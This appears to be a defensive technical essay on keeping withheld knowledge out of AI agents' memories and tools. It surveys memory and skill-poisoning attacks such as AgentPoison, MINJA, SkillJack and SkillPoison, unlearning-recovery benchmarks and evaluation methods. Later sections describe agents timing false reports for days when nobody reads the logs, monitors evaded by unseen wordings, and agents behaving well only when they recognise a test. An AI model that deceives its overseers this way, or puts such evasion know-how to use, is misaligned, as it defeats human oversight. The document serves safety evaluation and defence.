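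Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and pose no immediate threat to the public. A curator could not have prevented these discoveries by deleting a document that described the weaknesses, because no such document was publicly known. Withholding the mathematics itself would have made the models useless for much legitimate work. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did.

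Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, which is a form of curation. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both steps are necessary because hiding the findings does not stop another capable model from repeating the work. The companies are also moving their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses, and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Making knowledge useless may protect people better than hiding it when it is too easy to rediscover.

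Cryptography may be unusually well suited to this kind of discovery, because some results are easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even when a computer has checked the proof, experts often have to confirm that the proven theorem is the intended one.

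An agent that can test its guesses by running code can discard the wrong ones and keep going. It cannot test a guess about an incubation temperature without a laboratory, and it cannot work out a name by reasoning if the available text doesn't narrow down the possibilities. Curation should therefore work better for laboratory details and private facts than for weaknesses in software or mathematics.

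Agents sometimes try to look up an answer instead of working it out. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tested agents that had to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, the agents sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of experimenting. A curator testing whether an agent can derive a withheld fact has to remove such records first.

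### When the user already has the text

A common reply to worries about in-context relearning is that a person who can paste a passage into a prompt can also read it. O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about web search, and their open-book test supports it. They designed its questions to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, so such a reader would have gained almost nothing by asking the model.

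A model adds little to a passage the user supplies when the passage is short and clear and the user only wants the fact in it. It can add more when the passage is a specialist protocol. A novice may have the whole text and still not understand it, while a model can explain the terms, adapt the steps to other equipment and suggest why an attempt failed. For this the model uses its general knowledge of biology, which filtering for hazardous material is meant to leave in place.

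The reply also fails when no single passage contains the answer. A person could have the staff list, the calendar and the training record and not think to combine them. In cryptography, reading the published description of a method is very different from finding the flaw in it.

The person who has the text is sometimes not the person who benefits from it. One expert can write a prompt or skill file that thousands of others load into their own agents without understanding it. An agent may also retrieve a passage that its user has never seen and would not have known to look for.

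With deception, there may be no user to compare the agent with. Suppose an agent works out from the calendar that nobody will read the logs next Friday. The risk depends on whether the agent would act on this, not on whether an employee could have worked it out too. The employee may never learn that the agent has worked this out.

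## How withheld material gets back into the store

Deleting a document keeps its contents from an agent only until somebody or something puts them back. This return of withheld material to the store or the context, called reintroduction, often involves no attacker. For example, a curator may delete the staff rota on Monday, and a user may upload it again on Wednesday to ask about holiday cover. The agent can then once again look up who reads the logs on Fridays. Material can return by six main routes.

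| Route | Sign to look for | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A user uploads or pastes a text | Search finds a withheld subject in an item that a user added | Write permissions |
| The agent saves a web page | An item from an outside address is newer than the last review | A filter on everything the agent saves |
| Several agents share a memory | An agent retrieves items that neither it nor its users supplied | Separate stores, with a person approving each transfer |
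| Somebody installs a skill file from outside | The folder differs from the approved version, or uses tools its task does not need | Quarantine and repeat scans |
| The agent learns from records of past tasks | A new skill has no known source, or omits conditions that its source contained | Screening the records and noting which skills came from them |
| A summary outlives its source | The agent still knows a fact after the curator deletes the original | Tracing and deleting derived items |

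### Misbehaving agents and restored abilities

Research on these routes often conflates two failures. In one, an attacker plants text that makes the agent misbehave, for example by sending its user's passwords to a stranger. In the other, the agent regains an ability that the curator had removed. The difference matters for defense because a scanner that looks for hostile instructions is unlikely to flag text that restores an ability, such as a laboratory protocol. That text may be accurate, well meant and exactly what the user asked for.

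Most research on attacks measures misbehavior. Chalef and colleagues summarize two earlier attacks that later work builds on. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker puts records containing a trigger into an agent's memory. A later question with the same trigger retrieves those records, which steer the agent. In MINJA (2025), the attacker achieves this without access to the memory, by only sending questions that lead the agent to write the harmful records itself.

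A few studies measure restored knowledge directly, but none involves an attacker tampering with the store. Lin and colleagues found that giving unlearned models a memory raised their scores on the unlearned facts in five of six cases. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* reports that unlearning lowered a model's score on facts about public figures from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools such as web search, the unlearned model scored 68.6, more than the original model had scored without tools. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) and *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could still produce facts deleted from the store.

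All four studies concern facts, and none tested whether a dangerous procedure could return to the store. If one did, the open-book results for filtered models suggest that an agent could immediately use at least the facts in it.

### Uploads, saved pages and shared memories

The simplest protection is to control who may write to the store. If an upload stays in the session of the user who made it, it reaches only that user, who already had the material, and it disappears when the session ends.

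Write permissions help less when the agent itself writes to the store. An agent that finds a withheld fact on the web may save the page, and later sessions can then find the fact even with web search switched off. A fact that the curator has deleted may also remain in the model's weights. The model can then mention it in an answer, and the harness may save that answer. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "backflow" for knowledge that moves between weights and memory in either direction.

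A filter on writes can catch some of this. Saleh and colleagues tested one that keeps a coded fingerprint of each deleted fact and compares every proposed entry with it, which makes the list less sensitive than one containing the facts themselves. The filter blocked every attempt to save a deleted secret again. But it blocks only exact matches, so a paraphrase or even a changed capital letter would get past it. It also does nothing about copies already in the store.

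The same experiment measured how much saving recovered secrets helps agents produce them in a new session. With Qwen2.5-7B, agents could produce all 76 secrets if they had saved them and 64 if they had not. For two other models, saving made no consistent difference, probably because the copies already in memory were enough.

For web access, *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* proposes extra training that lowered the unlearned model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its score without them. The training protects only agents built on the model that received it.

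Agents that share a memory can pass material to one another. In the system that Chalef and colleagues describe, agents do not share skills across separate areas by default. A person has to publish a skill to another area, where the copy must pass that area's own checks. This should slow the spread of a bad entry, but their evaluation measured task success, not resistance to attack. Separate areas would not help against an attack like MINJA if the attacker and the victim use the same agent.

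### Skill files from public collections

Public websites offer tens of thousands of skill files that anyone can install. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 of them from two sites. Software flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran each in isolation for up to a minute at a time. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single attacker had made more than half of these. Many stole passwords or other data, while others tried to override the agent's instructions. The written instructions contained 84% of the vulnerabilities in these skills, so scanning only the code would have missed most of them. The sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

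The true number is probably higher. The researchers rechecked 413 suspicious skills that had passed the trial run and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, the trial run missed about 80 attacks. Another 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not gone off in the time allowed.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 31,132 public skills and classified 26.1% as vulnerable. That is about 160 times the rate in the other survey, because this one counted risky patterns, including developers' honest mistakes, whereas the 157 skills were designed to misbehave and did so when run. Both surveys are about security, and neither counted skills that would restore a withheld ability.

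Quarantine means keeping a new skill out of the agent's reach until someone reviews it. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's text before use and sends high-scoring skills to a person. The detector misses behavior that exists only in the accompanying code, so a curator has to scan the code separately.

Scanning again with a different tool is also worthwhile. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of about 150,000 public skills that flagged 620, of which reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were on three sites that already had their own security checks. More than a third of the alarms were false, so a person still has to review what the scanner flags.

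Even a perfect detector of malicious skills would let most withheld material through. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) found that 705 of 29,257 skills that had passed every scanner contained instructions for agents to take actions prohibited by the relevant policies. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) instead lists what each skill makes possible, regardless of its author's intent. Half of the listings it covers showed signs that they could run system commands. Such a list helps a curator who wants to restrict tools, but a skill file that contains a dangerous protocol may need no special tools. Curators should therefore put skill files through the same subject filters as documents.

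Removing a malicious skill may not undo its effects. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, describes one that writes an attacker's text into the agent's memory. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found some that plant further hidden skills. After uninstalling a malicious skill, a curator has to check everything the agent saved while the skill was installed.

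### Task records that turn into skills

An attacker may not need to write a harmful skill if the agent will write it for them. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that turn records of past tasks into skills. It assumed an attacker who can add a record to the collection the agent learns from but cannot directly change the skill library. The researchers wrote 65 records in which a harmful action appeared to serve an ordinary purpose, such as making a backup, and gave them to two existing systems that extract skills.

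Extracting skills from the records made the harm harder to detect. When SkillX did the extraction, a language model judge flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious but only 11.4% of the skills made from them. With Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%, and the system produced skills from only 41.5% of the records. A curator should therefore screen records before the agent learns from them, provided that the judge does not also flag too many ordinary ones.

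Harmless-looking names and descriptions explain part of the drop. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their content, but 10% when also given their names and descriptions. A reviewer could therefore check each skill once with its description hidden.

Ordinary cleanup did not remove the attack. In a test of 25 tasks, SkillX selected a harmful skill in ten. After the researchers deleted the poisoned records, it still did so in eight, which they report as 80% persistence. The deletion left the skill library unchanged, so even this small drop may be chance. These figures count how often the system selected a skill that automatic detectors judged harmful, not how often an agent carried out the harm. All the tests used a single language model.

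The obvious remedy is to track which records each skill came from and withdraw those skills when somebody deletes a record, as Chalef and colleagues' system does. SkillJack also recommends this and tests two other defenses. Reviewing skills before they entered the library cut harmful selections to one in 15 tasks, and a monitor that blocked listed risky actions cut them to none. With both defenses in place, there were harmful selections in two of 15 tasks. SkillJack suggests that the review removed some skills, so the system chose others whose actions the monitor did not recognize. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

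The monitor did much worse on Anything2Skill, where 85% of tasks still triggered a harmful skill. The rate fell to 20% only after the researchers added the missed actions to the monitor's list, because this kind of monitor blocks the wordings its makers have already seen.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful guidance can also form from records of real successes. The attacker chooses up to 15 successful attempts in which some habit suited the task, and attaches notes that credit the success to that habit. The agent then learns to apply the habit to tasks it does not suit. The refund lesson formed in a similar way without an attacker.

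The attack succeeded in 17.9% to 95.7% of cases, depending on the type of task and the learning system. In the worst case, the skill cut agents' accuracy at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing from 78.6% to 3.8%, far below the roughly 50% they would get by guessing.

Learning only from verified successes does not stop this attack, because every record passes verification. Refusing outside notes about why an attempt succeeded may help. In one system, leaving out the notes raised accuracy from 24% to 96% on a reasoning task and from 57.6% to 90.5% on the sentence comparisons. On programming tasks, doing so raised accuracy only from 44.1% to 45.2%, well below the 53.6% that agents reached without an attack.

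The same researchers retested SkillJack on two other learning systems, where it produced the complete harmful behavior in only three of 18 attempts. It succeeded much more often on some tasks in their main comparison, including 84% of the time on one, so how dangerous it is seems to depend heavily on the system.

Neither study began by removing an ability from the agent, so both measure misbehavior rather than whether a removed ability returns. But an agent could accidentally restore one by the same route if it turned its record of following a restricted protocol into a skill that every user could load. Such a skill needs the protocol's access label, just as a saved summary does.

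### Summaries that outlive their source

An agent with a memory makes many copies of stored material in normal use. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), an agent's memory software wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of the database file, in the search index and in backups. One version of Mem0, the memory program that Lin and colleagues used, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. A search would not normally return this leftover text, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to read the files.

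Saleh and colleagues gave an agent an invented secret, had the memory system summarize the agent's records, and then deleted the record containing the secret but kept the summary. A control agent went through the same steps without ever seeing the secret. When asked one direct question, the first agent gave the exact secret in 68% of 200 cases, and the control agent never did.

The summaries copied the records word for word, which made recovery easy. In another test, the store held the secret only as three parts in separate entries, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models still rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

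Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted entry reduced recovery to zero. This result depends on a complete record of each summary's sources, which the experiment had but many real systems lack. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), software often destroys this record when it condenses memories. Curators therefore need to record sources from the beginning, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes doing so for every message. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything derived from a deleted source, then republishes only the items it has repaired and checked.

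If there is no record of where the memory's entries came from, a curator can rebuild the memory from approved material. Wang and colleagues compared this with simple deletion on medical exam questions. Agents answered 88% of the targeted questions correctly after deletion and 72% after a rebuild. The correct answers that remained after the rebuild presumably came from the model's weights and from guessing.

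Tracing also misses facts that can be inferred from records with a different origin. MemCut tests this with 456 secrets hidden in long conversations. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. Together they reveal a connection that none of them states. If D is the set of messages that state a secret and each set S is a smallest combination of other messages that implies it, then deleting a set of messages X removes the secret only when

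D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

To remove a secret, the curator has to delete every message that states it directly and at least one message from each combination that reveals it indirectly. A typical secret had about 16 such combinations, but they overlapped, so deleting three well-chosen messages usually removed at least one from every combination.

After Zhang and colleagues deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them, models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. The researchers then ran a search that returned 20 messages and had a model choose ten of them to delete as well. After this, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although ten deletions would have been enough for any secret if the search had found the right messages and the model had chosen them.

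The main problem was finding the right messages. Chains like the one from the firm to the spouse were especially hard to break, because the later links share few words with the request to forget. In further tests, choosing ten messages from a larger pool worked better than deleting all 20 in the original pool. Before deciding what to delete, a curator who wants to hide the connection should therefore search for the owner and the spouse as well as the firm.

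## Testing whether the limit holds

After a curator deletes a secret and everything software made from it, the agent may still be able to produce the secret in another way. Testing only the model or only the store can miss this, so the curator has to test the whole agent.

### The definition of recoverability

Lin and colleagues define recoverability as a worst case:

Rec(A) = sup over c ∈ C and α ∈ 𝔄 of E[S(τ(x; c, α))]

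- A is the agent, and x is a question about the withheld knowledge.
- c is a condition from the set C, such as the model alone or the model with its memory.
- α is a strategy from the set 𝔄 of permitted ways to prompt the agent, converse with it and use its tools.
- τ is the full record of what the agent does with the question, including what it retrieves, which tools it calls, what it saves and what it answers.
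- S scores how much of the withheld knowledge appears in that record.
- E averages the score over the questions, and sup (short for "supremum") picks the highest average that any combination of condition and strategy can reach.

An agent that answers nothing would have a low Rec(A) and be useless, so the definition also limits lost usefulness. If A⁻ is the agent after the removal, it passes when

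Rec(A⁻) ≤ ε_f and Util(A) − Util(A⁻) ≤ ε_r

where Util is the agent's average score on questions about everything else, and ε_f and ε_r are limits that the evaluator chooses. On a four-option test, ε_f has to allow for the 25% that guessing scores.

S covers the whole record, so an agent that looks up a forbidden fact and then declines to repeat it still counts as having recovered it. This matters if users can read the agent's logs. No evaluator can try every strategy, so a measured value is only a lower bound on the true value.

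### Results for agents with memory and search

Lin and colleagues applied this approach to six models, which they had made by using three unlearning methods on each of two original models to make them forget ten of 200 fictitious authors. Each model answered questions alone, with a memory, with a search tool and with both. In each cell below, the first number is the word-overlap score on questions about the forgotten authors, and the second is the score on questions about the other 190.

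| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL variant | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
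| Qwen3-8B, KL variant | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

On Qwen, the KL variant had the lowest forget score of the three methods when the model worked alone (16.8). The score rose to 30.1 with memory and to 36.9 with both memory and search, where it was the highest of the three methods. Someone who tested only the model would have picked the method that did worst in the complete agent.

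Search lowered every score, including those for authors the models were supposed to remember. A working search tool should raise scores on those questions, so the low forget scores with search are not evidence of forgetting. Some of the drop comes from empty answers. After gradient difference, Qwen returned nothing for 58% of the forget questions. If those answers scored zero, the rest averaged 4.1 / 0.42, or about 10, still only half of what the model scored alone. The same correction for the KL variant gives about 20, so empty answers can account for its whole drop.

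Llama gave no empty answers with search, so its answers must have become worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that the search results may have conflicted with what unlearning had done to the model's own knowledge, but they did not test this. In one of their examples, Qwen answered a question about one author by describing another author's childhood, which suggests a simpler failure.

Search results contributed almost nothing to the score of 36.9 either. With both sources available, Qwen called the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget questions after the KL variant was applied. The rise from 30.1 must have another cause, perhaps the different prompt.

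The benchmark also doesn't test the second half of the definition. Lin and colleagues tested the original models only without memory or search, so nobody can calculate how much usefulness the complete agents lost.

### Whether the memory held the forgotten facts

The paper contradicts itself about what the agents could look up. A caption says that neither the memory nor the searchable pages contained any record of the forgotten authors. But the description of the searchable collection lists 200 authors and 4,000 facts, which is the full set, and the conclusion says that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed, which is possible only if the memory contained those facts.

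The scores fit the caption better, at least for the memory. Averaged over the six models, memory raised the score on the other authors by 22 points and the score on the forgotten authors by 4. If the memory had covered everyone equally well, the two gains should have been similar. But Lin and colleagues show one answer in which Qwen, given the memory, correctly said that a forgotten author's mother was a zoologist, which it had not done without the memory. That detail is hard to guess, but it may have come from the weights, since unlearning had left much of Qwen's knowledge of parents' professions intact. The paper does not settle whether the memory covered the forgotten authors, but searching it for the ten authors' names would.

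The way the benchmark scores answers makes it harder still to tell. The score is

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "The father of Ines Marrow kept a lighthouse". The wrong answer "The father of Ines Marrow kept a bakery" shares seven of its eight words and scores 88%. The correct answer "He was a lighthouse keeper" shares two words and scores 31%.

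Other researchers have measured how high a model can score without having learned the material. They used the same set of authors but a different measure, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in the same order. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, a copy of Qwen3-8B that had never trained on the 20 authors scored 37.5%, and a copy trained on them scored 84.8%. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, found corresponding scores of 39% and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B.

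The two measures are not interchangeable, but a model that didn't know the answers could score roughly 36.9 by following a familiar sentence pattern. Lin and colleagues' original models may also have known little about the authors before anyone tried to make the models forget. The original models scored 49.8 and 43.6, whereas a model that has learned the answers well reproduces them almost word for word and scores highly on either measure.

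The benchmark therefore shows that unlearning results for a model tested alone do not predict how the complete agent will score, but it does not establish that memory brought the forgotten facts back.

### Better ways to score an answer

Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with the true answer, several false ones and the answer of a model never trained on the author, and pick the closest in meaning. GPT-4o matched a quarter of Llama's answers to the true one after NPO, and 51% after gradient difference. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses. Word overlap alone would have suggested complete forgetting after NPO, because Llama's was 36%, lower than that of the model never trained on the authors.

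Judging answers by meaning also catches correct ones that are worded unexpectedly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows that, on questions about famous people, word overlap can score wrong answers too high and correct ones too low. It instead uses a judge that answers yes only if a response contains all the requested information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) finds that language models often judge more accurately than the older measures. A safety test should also give credit for partial answers.

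An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can also use them to compare true and false answers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that introduced the 200 authors, divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, adjusting for length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones on average, even if it no longer writes it.

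### When the tools do hold the answers

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* gives a clearer case, because the agent could search both the web and a purpose-built database of documents about the public figures that the model had unlearned. Qwen3-8B scored 58.2 on facts about these people before unlearning and 28.3 afterwards. With tools, unlearning made almost no difference, as the unlearned model scored 86.0 and the original model 86.7. These are also word-overlap scores, but the unlearned model's 58-point gain from tools is too large for phrasing to explain.

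Extra training against this use of tools lowered the score to 33.8. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the benefit remained when the researchers replaced several search tools with others of the same kind. But the smaller model still called a tool on 63.6% of the forbidden questions, down from 76.6%. The researchers scored only final answers, so an agent that found a fact but left it out of its answer would count as safe, although Lin and colleagues' definition would count this as a failure.

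### Removing knowledge from the weights and the memory together

In a February 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried to remove chosen information from both a medical model and its memory. Their method first blocks and deletes the chosen records and anything that depends only on them. It then trains the model to respond to the chosen questions as a randomly initialized model would, so that it becomes uncertain rather than confidently wrong.

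On 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 89% to 73%, while accuracy on new questions stayed at about 92%. The score on a separate test of the memory fell from 78% to 14%. In a short simulated conversation, searches that had always found the deleted records no longer found any of them.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from changing the weights. Accuracy was 74.3% after changing only the weights, 85.7% after deleting only from the memory, and 73.0% after doing both. The gap between the first and last results is too small to show that the combination lowered accuracy further. The combination was somewhat better at hiding which questions the model had trained on. A statistical attack that tried to identify them scored 0.552 against the combination and 0.583 against the weight change alone, where 0.5 means guessing.

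A score of 73% is also hard to interpret as forgetting. The model answers about nine in ten new exam questions correctly because it knows medicine, so a model that had never seen the chosen 100 should do about as well on them. A much lower score means training taught it to do badly on those questions specifically. That may be acceptable for safety, but the low score can reveal what somebody wanted to hide. Rezaei and colleagues make the same point about models that refuse to answer questions about authors they were trained to forget.

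### A test plan

These studies suggest that a curator's own test should include two sets of questions. The first covers the withheld material, and the curator confirms that the full store contains each answer and the curated store does not. The second covers permitted work, to measure how much less useful the agent becomes. The agent then takes the test in up to five versions.

1. Closed-book: the store is empty and the tools are off.
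2. Curated store: the agent has the store and tools that its users will have.
3. Full store: the withheld documents are back, in an isolated copy of the system.
4. Answer supplied: the evaluator puts a passage with the answer directly into the context.
5. Retraining: the evaluator retrains the model and repeats the closed-book test. This version is necessary if outsiders can download or retrain the model.

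The fourth version checks the test itself. If the agent does badly even when given the answer, it may be refusing or misreading the questions, so a low score with the curated store is little evidence that curation worked. If the agent does well when given the answer but badly with the full store, the search tool is probably failing, as it seems to have done in AUBench.

In the second and third versions, the evaluator should try many strategies, such as rewording questions, splitting them into steps and telling the agent to ignore its documents. Reporting the highest score can overstate the agent's ability. Suppose the agent's true score is 33% whichever of 20 strategies the evaluator uses. On 100 questions, each measured score is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will be about 42% by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using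 half of the questions to choose the best strategy and reporting that strategy's score on the other half.

The retraining version needs a control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about the others. The model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written, because it was released before anyone invented these authors and so had no lost knowledge of them to recover. An evaluator can measure this effect by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. If no such model exists, the evaluator can instead use questions about newly invented facts in the same format.

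The test should include as much retraining as an attacker could carry out, so O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of steps rather than a few examples.

Prompts can also smuggle in answers. Feng and colleagues reexamined the string of text with which Łucki and colleagues had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology to about 54%. The string was 100 tokens long, and each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold

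100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the correct letters for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string was therefore long enough to carry the answers. To show that a string can do this, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small model to the test and used it to compose one. Adding that string raised the original small model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This does not prove that the earlier string worked in the same way, but it gives evaluators a reason to also try every elaborate prompt on a model that lacks the knowledge.

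Results also depend on the test's format. Feng and colleagues found that the string restored accuracy when they took the model's most probable letter as the answer, but helped little when the model had to write out its answer. A curator worried about written instructions should include questions that require the model to write them.

### A worked example

Suppose a curator gives the same multiple-choice test, with four options per question, to two agents with the same knowledge store. One agent uses an ordinary model, and the other uses a model whose developer filtered the test's subject out of its training data. All the scores in this example are invented.

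| Version | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 62% | 27% |
| Curated store | 64% | 33% |
| Full store | 85% | 82% |
| Answer supplied | 91% | 89% |

The effect of curation is the share of the margin above guessing (25%) that it removes:

effect = (full − curated) / (full − 25)

For the ordinary model, this is (85 − 64) / (85 − 25) = 21/60, or 35%. For the filtered model, it is (82 − 33) / (82 − 25) = 49/57, or 86%.

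The curator did about equally well in both cases. Curation can't push a score below the closed-book score, so it could have removed at most 23 points from the ordinary model's score and 55 from the filtered model's. It removed 21 and 49, about 90% of what was possible each time. To limit the agent with the ordinary model further, the company would have to change the model.

The filtered model's 33% is also above the 25% expected from guessing. If the agent guesses on every question it can't answer, it can answer (33 − 25) / 75 of the test, or about one in nine questions. The curator should check which questions those are, because one of them may concern the step that matters most. The score's precision also depends on the number of questions. With 200, the 95% margin of error around 33% is about 6.5 points, so the true score could be barely above guessing or nearly 40%.

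### What zero successes can show

For a dangerous procedure, an evaluator may count successful attempts instead of correct answers. Suppose 300 independent attempts to get the procedure out of the agent all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, for attempts of the kind in the test.

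Even for such attempts, a rate below 1% may not be low enough. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 300 attempts in a test will fail 22% of the time, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and the ten always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 10%.

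The calculation does not hold for an adaptive attacker, who reads each refusal, changes the approach and concentrates on whatever comes closest to working. That attacker's attempts are therefore neither independent nor typical of the ones in the test. There may be a method that works every time but that none of the 300 attempts resembled, and more attempts of the same kind would not reveal it.

For this case, the evaluator needs people who know how the safeguards work and have time to find a way around them. If they fail, the evaluator can't report a success rate, only how much effort was not enough. For example, the report could say that four specialists with full knowledge of the curated store spent two weeks and did not recover the procedure. That result no longer applies once a better model or a new method of attack appears.

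### Testing for deception

A test for deception has to put the agent in a situation where lying would help it, and then compare what the agent reports with what it did. A quiz cannot measure deception, because an honest agent may correctly explain how to mislead an auditor, and an agent that intends to mislead one may give a wrong answer on purpose.

Showing that an agent lied requires records it cannot edit, such as logs of whether it ran a software test, and evidence that it knew the truth, because a false report may be an honest mistake. Running the same task with no reason to lie gives a baseline for mistakes. The evaluator should record how often lies succeed as well as how often the agent tells them, since the bidding agents with new lessons won far more contracts while lying about as often as before.

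The comparison between stores also needs a different design. Suppose a company withholds the rota showing which days someone reads the logs. The evaluator gives the agent 400 tasks that tempt it to file a false report, half on days when someone reads the logs and half on days when nobody does. These results are again invented.

| Store | False reports on checked days | False reports on unchecked days |
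|---|---|---|
| Full, with the rota | 4 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Curated, without the rota | 14 of 200 | 14 of 200 |

The agent files 28 false reports with or without the rota, so a test that only counted lies would show no effect from curation. But removing the rota raises the share of false reports that fall on a day when somebody could catch them from one in seven to half. The agent is no more honest after curation, but its lies are easier to discover because it can no longer choose safe moments to tell them.

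A single session is too short to test for lies that depend on memory, so the evaluator should raise the same topic again in later sessions, with and without the agent's saved notes. The tasks should also look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. The test scenarios and their scoring rules are facts about oversight that could help an agent recognize a test, so the curator should keep them out of any store the agent can search.
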